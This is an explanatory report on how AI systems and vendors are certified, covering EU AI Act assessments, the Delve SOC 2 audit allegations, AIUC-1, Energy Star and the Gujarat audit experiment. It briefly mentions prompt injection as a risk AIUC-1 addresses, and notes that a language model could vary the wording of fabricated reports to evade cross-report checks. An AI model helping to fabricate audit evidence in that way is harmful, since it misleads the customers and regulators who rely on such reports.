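The training method may explain the low confidence. It compared only the proportions of the system's four scores with the right answer, so it did not push the winning score to be large. Suppose the scores for a face are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the winner e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3), or 27 per cent. If every score were 40 times as large, the winner would get 95 per cent, but the system would still choose the same emotion for every face. A rise in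 confidence is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved.

### The revised system

The researchers replaced the baseline, which had about 1,700 parameters, with a network that has over 300,000, and changed how they trained it. They added a third collection of photographs and labelled every image by race, gender and age group. They also altered copies of the images to imitate poor light, blur and head coverings.

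The revised system had an accuracy of 68.19 per cent on test images, 14 points above the baseline. It is very probably better than the baseline, but the difference is not an exact measure of the improvement because the two figures come from different sets of images. The researchers had also halved the number of "calm" faces, which could have made the task easier or harder. Running both versions on the same images would give a fair comparison.

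Average confidence rose to 78.7 per cent and entropy fell to 0.53, which Autischer and colleagues count as improvements. However, confidence should match accuracy, which was about 68.2 per cent. If the 78.7 per cent is an average over all the test images, the revised system is overconfident, whereas the baseline's confidence was much too low. Overconfidence can be worse for a user who trusts the system.

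But the paper does not state which predictions the average covers. Accuracy on the training images was 78.75 per cent, almost the same as the confidence figure, so the average may come from those images. If so, it would show only that confidence matched accuracy on the training faces. The average could also cover only the correct predictions. An outside tester could quickly check whether confidence matches accuracy on new faces by grouping the test predictions by confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

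### Who decided what counted as a pass

The revised system passed on accuracy because it scored 68.19 per cent, above the minimum of 60 per cent. The paper does not explain who set this minimum or why. The system would have failed if the minimum had been 70 per cent.

The researchers had to make similar judgements about the results for different groups. Accuracy was 69.78 per cent for women and 66.22 per cent for men. It was nearly 70 per cent for white faces and about 62 per cent for African-American faces, a gap of 7.85 points that the researchers call acceptable without giving a limit. For people over 70, accuracy was 45.61 per cent, more than 22 points below every other age group and under the 60 per cent minimum for the system as a whole.

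Autischer and colleagues accepted this last gap because they could not find more photographs of people over 70, who are not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be fixed before the system was certified for other uses. This is reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake may only send the film in the wrong direction. Yet their summary of the assessment describes the demographic gaps as within acceptable bounds "across all tested categories", so a customer who read only the summary would not learn about the problem.

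The group labels are another weak point. The researchers used a program called FairFace to estimate each person's race, gender and age from the photograph. If FairFace often misjudges the age of older people, the figure of 45.61 per cent applies to a somewhat different group from the one reported.

The researchers also chose the scope. They assessed reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, after an analysis that rated both as medium risk. They acknowledge that they left out other dimensions with the same rating for lack of time. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product had passed for reliability and fairness without mentioning data protection, even though the product films customers' faces.

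Even so, the assessment uncovered missing data and misleading probabilities that the existing documents had not revealed, and the researchers could fix much of this because they controlled the code and the training. An outsider with only the finished system could have found some of the faults but repaired none of them. But the same team chose the scope, built the system, tested it and decided that it passed, and nobody outside the team tested the result. Others still can, because the researchers published their code and model, though Annex VI does not require a company to publish either.

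### What a notified body would have tested

A notified body would have examined much more than the researchers did, but it might not have run any tests. *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law, sets out the procedure. The body first assesses the provider's quality management system. It then examines the technical documentation for each AI system and can get full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary.

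Assessment under Annex VII is mainly an audit. If the documentation leaves doubts, the notified body may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. It must run adequate tests itself only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

The scope would have been wider for the emotion recognition system, because the body has to consider all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider could not have left out cybersecurity or human oversight for lack of time. The body would probably have asked where the 60 per cent minimum came from and whether the system was suitable for visitors over 70. It could have refused a certificate, with detailed reasons, but the Act doesn't contain an accuracy figure for it to apply.

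It is less certain that the body would have noticed the baseline's 27 per cent confidence. The documents gave accuracy and tables of which emotions the system confused, neither of which shows confidence. An experienced assessor might have asked for it, but a less experienced one might have been satisfied with the provider's tests, in which case Annex VII would not have required the body to run its own.

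The procedure also does not require a trial with real visitors in a dark gallery. The accuracy figures measure how often the system agreed with the labels on photographs, not how often it recognises what a person in front of the webcam feels. A notified body could find the provider's tests inadequate for this reason, but it would have to raise the point itself.

The provider may choose any notified body with the right designation, but must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another one. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. After the body issues a certificate, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. The body must also periodically audit the quality management system, and may test the AI again during these audits.

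## The Delve allegations: audit reports that had the right form

Most companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU will be able to assess their own compliance. But a company that sells software to large American businesses usually needs an outside auditor, because its customers ask for a SOC 2 report, which only a certified public accountant (CPA) may issue. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, had been writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies this.

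### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC examinations, which date from 2011. A SOC 2 examination covers a company's controls, the measures it takes to protect its customers' data, such as limiting who can log in. It usually covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

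A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Suppose a company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type I report, it needs a sensible procedure for doing this. For a Type II report, the auditor should also sample employees who left during the period and check when the company closed their accounts.

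The report opens with the auditor's opinion and a signed statement by the company's management. It then gives the company's description of its systems and a list of controls with the auditor's tests and results. The company may write the description and choose the controls, but the auditor has to design the tests, weigh the evidence and reach the conclusions independently.

A customer about to give its data to a young AI company can't easily inspect the company's computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, often as a condition of the contract. Delve's advertised clients included Lovable, whose AI builds apps, and Bland, whose AI agents make phone calls. A SOC 2 report on Bland would cover how it protects data, not whether its agents give callers correct answers. Software vendors in this market often promise "compliance", a term that SOC 2 examiners never use, according to the Journal of Accountancy's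 *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

### What DeepDelver alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's software collects evidence for an audit and supplies much of the paperwork. In December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred of its clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver, a pseudonymous writer who claims to work for one of the clients, analysed the leaked files in *Delve* (2026).

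DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 259 of them Type II. The same sentence about device-scanning software appeared in 493 of the 494. This is the best-known figure in the affair, but it is fairly weak evidence of fraud. The sentence is part of the company's description, where a template is less of a problem, and reports that share a sentence can still differ in other ways.

The allegation about the auditors' part of the reports is more serious. DeepDelver found that some clients' drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results, in the same words as the other clients' drafts, before those clients had supplied a description of their company, a diagram of their systems or a signature. One draft had a page headed "Independent Service Auditor's Report" even though somebody had typed "g" in almost every field of the matching row of the spreadsheet.

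The one exception among the 494 was Duos Edge, part of a NASDAQ-listed company, which had written its own detailed description. But DeepDelver found that its report had the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the others. If so, the auditor's work stayed the same even when the company's description changed. A careful reader of this report alone could also have noticed that Duos Edge said the examination covered all five subjects, although the report had tests only for security.

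DeepDelver, who is anonymous, also describes working with Delve as a client and admits to having taken part in the alleged conduct. By this account, the writer's employer accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and Delve marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had undergone neither.

### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects nearly all of this. Delve says it is an automation platform and issues no compliance reports. It says it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final reports and opinions. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network of firms, which Delve describes as independent, accredited and widely used by other platforms.

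Delve says the overlap between reports is normal because many companies adopt the same set of controls and auditors supply the templates. It describes its board minutes, policies and forms as starting points that customers are responsible for revising, and says, "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence.'" Delve also says it has more than 120 automated connections to other software, while DeepDelver found 14.

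In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had halted all automation that touched the auditors' work. It offered every active customer a free re-audit and a free penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Kaushik believes an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, stole the spreadsheet and used it for a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

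Even if the spreadsheet was stolen, that would not make it less genuine. Kaushik calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet", and had told clients in December that it linked to draft audit reports. So both sides accept that the spreadsheet was Delve's and that Delve supplied drafts. Delve says the draft comes before the auditor's tests, but neither reply explains why a draft would already contain the results of those tests.

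The dispute is therefore about what the auditors did next. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of two clients, Ziina and Cluely, and found the text unchanged. For Ziina, the only addition was the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver claims the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. An auditor could have tested the controls, found the draft accurate and left it alone, but this becomes harder to believe as the number of unchanged drafts grows.

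### The position in December 2026

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had dropped it by April. The defendants in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires people to train AI, include Delve and a software company whose compliance Delve had reportedly certified. In an undated notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is "looking into" allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The AICPA can act against its own members but refers unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

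Some customers left Delve or ordered new checks, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Lovable had already switched to a competitor in late 2025. Wispr Flow, another AI company, carried out an internal audit, found gaps "between policy and implementation" and hired a different competitor. Bland announced that it would bring in an independent party. Wispr Flow's findings partly support DeepDelver's claims, although a company can fail to follow its own policies even when its compliance vendor has done nothing wrong. Kaushik wrote that a "significant number" of customers were working on re-audits, but gave no figure and no results. Results from auditors whom Delve did not choose would help show how many of the original reports were wrong.

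### Comparing 259 reports

Auditors can test some controls only if a relevant event has occurred, such as a security incident that the company had to handle. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports contained the same explanation, with the same missing verb, that the incident control was untestable "because there no security incidents reported during the engagement". All 259 also recorded no significant changes in key roles and no departing customers. Under the control for cybersecurity insurance, every report had a remark about incidents instead of a finding about insurance.

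A customer with one of these reports would have little reason for suspicion, because many small companies get through three months without an incident. Someone with all 259 can ask how likely it is that every company did. If each company has a probability p of an incident, and incidents at different companies are independent, the probability that n companies all have none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 per cent and there are 259 companies, this is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 2 in a million. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

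| Chance of an incident at each company | 1 clean report | 5 clean reports | 259 clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 77% |

Small companies may notice very few incidents that they consider worth reporting. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, 259 clean reports would not be surprising. DeepDelver concedes that there may have been no breaches.

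The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the companies all used Delve. If there was a 10 per cent chance that Delve's standard procedure led every client to record only catastrophic breaches, the chance of 259 clean reports would be at least about 10 per cent, whatever the rate of ordinary incidents. There may also have been fewer than 259 companies, since the spreadsheet contained test entries and repeated drafts. Even assuming independence, with 200 companies and a 5 per cent incident rate, the probability that all the reports would be clean rises to about 35 in a million.

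The lack of departing customers is much harder to explain. If one company in five loses a customer in three months, the chance that none of 259 companies loses one is less than one in a trillion trillion. A few may have had no customers to lose, but surely not all of them. If DeepDelver's count is right, at least some of these documents almost certainly contained false statements. The count doesn't show whether the auditors corrected them before signing.

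Comparing many reports can expose fabrication that no single report would reveal, but it mainly catches careless fabricators. Someone who varied the wording and included an incident in every twentieth report would pass this check, and a language model could make those changes in minutes.

The comparison also requires access to many reports. Only specified parties may see a SOC 2 report, so most customers see only their own suppliers' reports. DeepDelver had hundreds only because of the leak. Auditors had already noticed the pattern. A month before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from certain unnamed vendors were "all exactly the same". Schellman competes with the firms that sign such reports, but anyone with five of the reports could check the claim.

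### An outsider's signature and an outsider's test

An audit firm's signature on a SOC 2 report shows who takes responsibility for the opinion, but not whether anyone at the firm sampled an account or opened a log. Unless readers have another reason to trust the firm, they can be no more certain that someone ran the stated tests than they would be with a self-certified report.

Even a genuine audit can leave much of a report untested. Lovable's report came from Prescient Assurance, a firm that DeepDelver considers serious, and Prescient's tests were specific to Lovable. But Lovable's description in the report apparently came from Delve's template, and it mentioned secure connections and guarded entry points that Prescient had not tested. A customer who assumed the whole report was audited would have thought Prescient had verified these protections, when only Lovable had vouched for them.

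IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends that companies ask their auditor to confirm that it designed its own tests. It also recommends that companies pick five to ten of their published security claims at random and look for current evidence for each. The random check is the better safeguard, because an auditor willing to sign a false report would presumably sign a false confirmation too.

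### Is enforcement the problem?

SOC 2's rules already forbid what DeepDelver alleges, so a defender of SOC 2 could argue that the rules are sound and that nobody enforced them. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that the rules also cover the business arrangements around an audit. A software vendor may compromise an auditor's independence by setting the audit fee, imposing deadlines or supplying much of the auditor's work. Promising a "100% pass rate" may break the rules on advertising. DeepDelver claims that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered it for $6,000 with a second audit and a penetration test included, and boasted that it had never failed an audit.

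In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, a CPA, blames weak penalties and points to BF Borgers, a firm that audited public companies. Inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, yet the firm faced little punishment for years, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fabricating audit documents. Those were financial audits, which have a dedicated inspector. It is less clear who would catch a bad SOC 2 report on a private company. Corporate Compliance Insights puts more of the blame on SOC 2 itself and suggests that Delve may have "industrialized" an existing problem.

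The enforcement argument is right about the rules, but the way SOC 2 works also makes them hard to enforce. The reports are confidential, each reader sees only a few, and the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor.

The AICPA has started to address the problem that readers see too few reports. In May 2026, it advised peer reviewers, who inspect the work of other accounting firms, that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who sees an elevated risk may select several audits, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the audits do not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to let an outsider review its completed work. From June, AICPA staff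 also planned to contact the leaders of these peer reviews early.

Five files are enough to reveal copied tests, but too few to reveal an implausible lack of incidents. If 5 per cent of companies have an incident, five honest companies will all have clean reports 77 per cent of the time. Peer review also can't help with firms that never enrol.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer that tests

Even a properly audited SOC 2 report would reveal little about how an AI agent behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill this gap. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, covering areas from security and reliability to effects on society. They address risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read.

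An accredited auditor, initially Schellman, collects evidence and writes a report each year. AIUC runs the technical tests on the agent itself and repeats them every quarter. Testing the agent improves on an audit of documents, and frequent retests make it more likely that the agent in use resembles the one AIUC tested. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. Vendors also decide which products to certify and with which tools and data. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society.

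AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A lenient test would let AIUC issue more certificates and sell more insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders answer that leniency would cost them money, because they would bear the losses when certified agents failed.

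Their answer has some force, since an insurer that expects to pay for failures has a good reason to look for them. But that incentive applies only to agents AIUC insures, losses the policy covers, and the share of those losses AIUC does not pass on to other insurers. An agent that rejects suitable job applicants unnoticed may never lead to a claim. Insurers also collect premiums before they pay for losses, which can tempt a young company to grow first and tighten its tests later. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by letting a laboratory with no stake in the insurance repeat a sample of its tests, and by publishing how many agents fail.

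## How certifiers respond to incentives: Energy Star and pollution audits in Gujarat

AIUC's founders argue that the company will test honestly because it has to pay for failures. The effect of such incentives is hard to measure in AI, because outsiders rarely know the right answer to check a certifier's report against. Two schemes outside AI offer better evidence. American investigators submitted false claims to Energy Star, the government's label for efficient appliances, and economists re-measured the pollution that auditors had reported at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

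### When a false claim pays

Suppose a vendor is deciding whether to claim that a biased hiring tool is fair. The claim would bring a gain G. Somebody checks the claim with probability q, and a check finds and reports the falsehood with probability d. If that happens, the vendor loses L, which includes lost sales as well as fines. For a vendor that cares only about money, the false claim pays if

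G > q × d × L.

A vendor might gain $2 million from a false claim and lose $20 million if caught. With a 20 per cent chance of a check and a 50 per cent chance that the check works, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $2 million, so the vendor breaks even. If the chance that the check works rises to 80 per cent, the expected loss is $3.2 million, which exceeds the gain.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a similar model that also includes the cost of preparing each kind of report. If lying saves the vendor $500,000 in testing and repairs, that saving counts towards G, and the expected loss has to reach $2.5 million to deter the lie. (The paper's final formula has this term the wrong way round, but its starting equations give the right result.)

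Doubling q, d or L has the same effect on the expected loss, but L is often hard to raise. The EU AI Act caps the fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million at €3 million, so a 10 per cent chance of getting caught means an expected fine of at most €300,000. For the fine alone to deter a violation worth €2 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 67 per cent.

Higher penalties can also lead inspectors to check less. In the example, checking 20 per cent of claims leaves the vendor indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If L doubles to $40 million, checking 10 per cent has the same effect, so an inspector who wants to save effort can check half as often while vendors lie as much as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites research on this "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduce inspection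 but deter offenders more than the theory predicts, so fines are probably more useful than the paradox suggests.

Repeated checks help if each one is a fresh chance to find the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, in one year, and 1 − 0.68³, or 69 per cent, over three years. But if the auditor misses the same one fault in five every time because the method can't detect it, the three-year figure falls to 63 per cent, and further audits can never raise it above 80 per cent. Repeating an audit may likewise add nothing if the auditor has a reason to stay silent.

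### What false claims do to honest vendors

False claims also hurt vendors whose claims are true. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* in 1970. Suppose half the hiring tools on the market are fair. A fair tool is worth $100,000 to an employer and costs $80,000 to provide, while an unfair one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Employers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Vendors of fair tools would lose money at that price, so they leave the market or stop spending on fairness. Employers then realise only unfair tools are left and pay at most $40,000.

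Each lost sale of a fair tool would have created $20,000 of value, so a reliable outside check could bring the fair vendors back only if it costs less than that.

Self-certification is therefore still the efficient choice when an outside check costs more than the harm it prevents. A $50,000 check that lowers the chance of a false claim from 10 to 4 per cent is worth the money only if a false claim would do more than about $830,000 of damage. Self-certification also works well if customers soon discover the truth for themselves and can go elsewhere, because q and d are then already high. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the same model might need outside verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. An email user can tell when a draft is bad,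 but an employer never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Energy Star's sham products

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. By 2009, the label covered more than 40,000 models, and buyers of many of them could claim tax credits or rebates. For most product types, manufacturers reported the energy use themselves.

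The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this system covertly. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, mobile phones and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15 of them and rejected two. It had not responded to the other three submissions when the investigation ended.

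All the products met the energy requirements on paper. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Staff questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20 per cent more efficient than any similar product on the list, but accepted an email confirming it. One of the investigators explains in Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the team started with fairly common products and submitted odder ones later. These included a petrol-powered alarm clock that was 18 inches high and had the model name "Black Gold". EPA officials told GAO that the clock's energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description.

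The results depended heavily on whether Energy Star required outside verification.

| Requirement | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own claim | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Staff rejected a ventilating fan because it was not in the trade association's register, and a light bulb because it lacked certification by a designated laboratory. But they approved an air cleaner that also needed outside verification, even though the investigators had left the laboratory's file number blank. Staff accepted an email saying that the product met the standard. The picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Requiring an outside test raises d only if somebody confirms that the test took place.

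GAO chose the products in its test deliberately, so 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of how many real products had false labels. GAO also did not test the checks that happen after a product goes on sale. Officials told GAO that manufacturers tested their competitors' products and reported false claims. This is a real safeguard for refrigerators, because a competitor can buy one and measure its electricity use. Complaints by competitors had led to action over some LG models. The EPA's own tests of products on the market covered only high-volume products.

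Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution would deter false claims, but some of the forms did not mention the relevant law and the rest cited the wrong title of the US Code. A false claim could clearly bring in business, since two of the sham companies received purchase requests from real businesses that had found them through Energy Star.

The EPA had already planned in December 2009 to have outside laboratories and trade organisations test most types of product before certification. After GAO's report, Energy Star overhauled its approval process, as Wendt describes in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. From 2011, manufacturers needed third-party certification to use the label.

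### When the auditee pays

Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the party being audited chooses and pays its auditor. This is normal in accounting, and most companies that need a SOC 2 report, including Delve's clients, get one this way. Hiring an auditor makes a check certain, so q is 100 per cent. But d may be low, because a strict auditor risks losing the client to a more lenient one.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one credit rating agency could go to another that would give it. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. This suggests that money affected the ratings, but nobody could check them directly against the true risk of default, which is much harder to measure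 than pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high potential for pollution have had to submit an annual audit by a certified outside firm. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases.

The formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the readings they reported.

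In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They identified 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the factory. These "back-checks" covered the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew that back-checks could happen, but not which readings the colleges would choose.

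In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in chimney gases, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with 73 per cent of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings.

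The results across all the pollutants, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, show how much the new rules changed the reports.

| Readings over the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| According to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The last two figures show a fall of about 80 per cent in false reports of compliance. If every violation that auditors reported was real, d was roughly 35 per cent under the old rules (they caught 15.5 of every 44.3 violations) and 86 per cent under the new ones (33.1 of every 38.5). The chance of an audit hardly changed. About three factories in ten submitted no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the groups.

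Factories also polluted less when auditors reported on them truthfully. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) This estimate excludes factories in a second experiment with more frequent inspections. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depended partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

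These results fit the inequality. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore stood to lose a lot from an accurate audit, while those slightly over the limit stood to lose little, and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most.

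### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed. From the start, every factory under the new rules got an assigned auditor, central payment at a higher fee and the possibility of back-checks. The sample was too small to test these separately, so the experiment does not show that changing who pays would be enough on its own.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If the fee were too low, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could simply keep the extra money or take a bribe from the factory.

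When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules, after allowing for earlier trends. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all these auditors at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

The experiment rules out the possibility that the new rules merely attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. An analysis comparing each firm with itself over the two years found that an auditor's reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a factory under the new rules. Firms that reported truthfully under the new rules still understated pollution at factories under the old ones.

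Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because the costs include pollution-control equipment but not the expense of running it. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that an outside auditor's honesty depends on the arrangement the auditor works under. But *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. For audits without an outside auditor, the first step would be to bring one in.

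Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could do much the same job. Brundage and colleagues put METR, one of the best-known evaluators of advanced AI models, at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Apollo concentrates on deception by models, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A random draw among organisations qualified to assess a particular risk might have only one candidate.

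Frontier AI auditors also have few potential clients. Independence rules in other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. A firm with five clients paying equal fees gets 20 per cent from each, and it would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also work for companies outside frontier AI.

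Auditors can also depend on clients for things other than payment. A Gujarat factory that did not submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. AI developers, by contrast, mostly decide whom to let in, so an evaluator may worry that a harsh report will end its access to future models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, for independence rules that do not address this. The rules also do not cover pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a well-paid job during an evaluation.

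In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the same critic points out that the Forum's members share staff and funders. Much of the money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators over these ties. Shared funders are a reason to want more varied evaluators, but they are weak evidence that any particular result was wrong. Some of these donors are very worried about dangerous AI, so their money could push evaluators towards harsher findings as easily as more lenient ones.

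The biggest difference is that AI often has no agreed method of measurement. The Gujarat colleges could use the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest AI assessors can reach different conclusions because they chose different tests, scoring rules or thresholds. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

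This makes an accuracy bonus risky, because assessors who earn more when a second assessor agrees with them have a reason to use the most common test, even if it misses the worst problems. Back-checks would work better for narrow claims, such as the ratio of selection rates on a fixed set of job applications. A second laboratory could run the same applications through the same version of the tool and should get closely matching results.

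### Pooled funds and assigned assessors

Several proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund it. Assigning auditors resembles the Gujarat reform, but voluntary participation is a serious weakness, because a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or regulators penalised it for doing so.

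In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest a common fund to which leading developers might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or by their figures about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and replace a company's assessor after a set period.

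The same percentage would not work for small vendors. One that spends $1 million would contribute $500, far too little to pay for a serious test. Rotation could also be expensive, since each new assessor has to learn how a complicated system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make payment compulsory. An oversight body would decide which assessors were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign and pay the assessors. Assessors could not sell advice to companies they evaluate. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI and could benefit from such a scheme, but compulsory fees would fix the main weakness of an opt-in system.

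The precedents they cite only partly support the idea. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, but still choose the auditors themselves. Britain's financial regulator comes closer, because it can appoint a reviewer and make the firm pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, is funded through an irrevocable trust but depends on Meta to top it up. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any particular payment model, because little evidence exists on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026, but Kalkar and colleagues report in November that the leading developers still choose and pay for their own evaluations.

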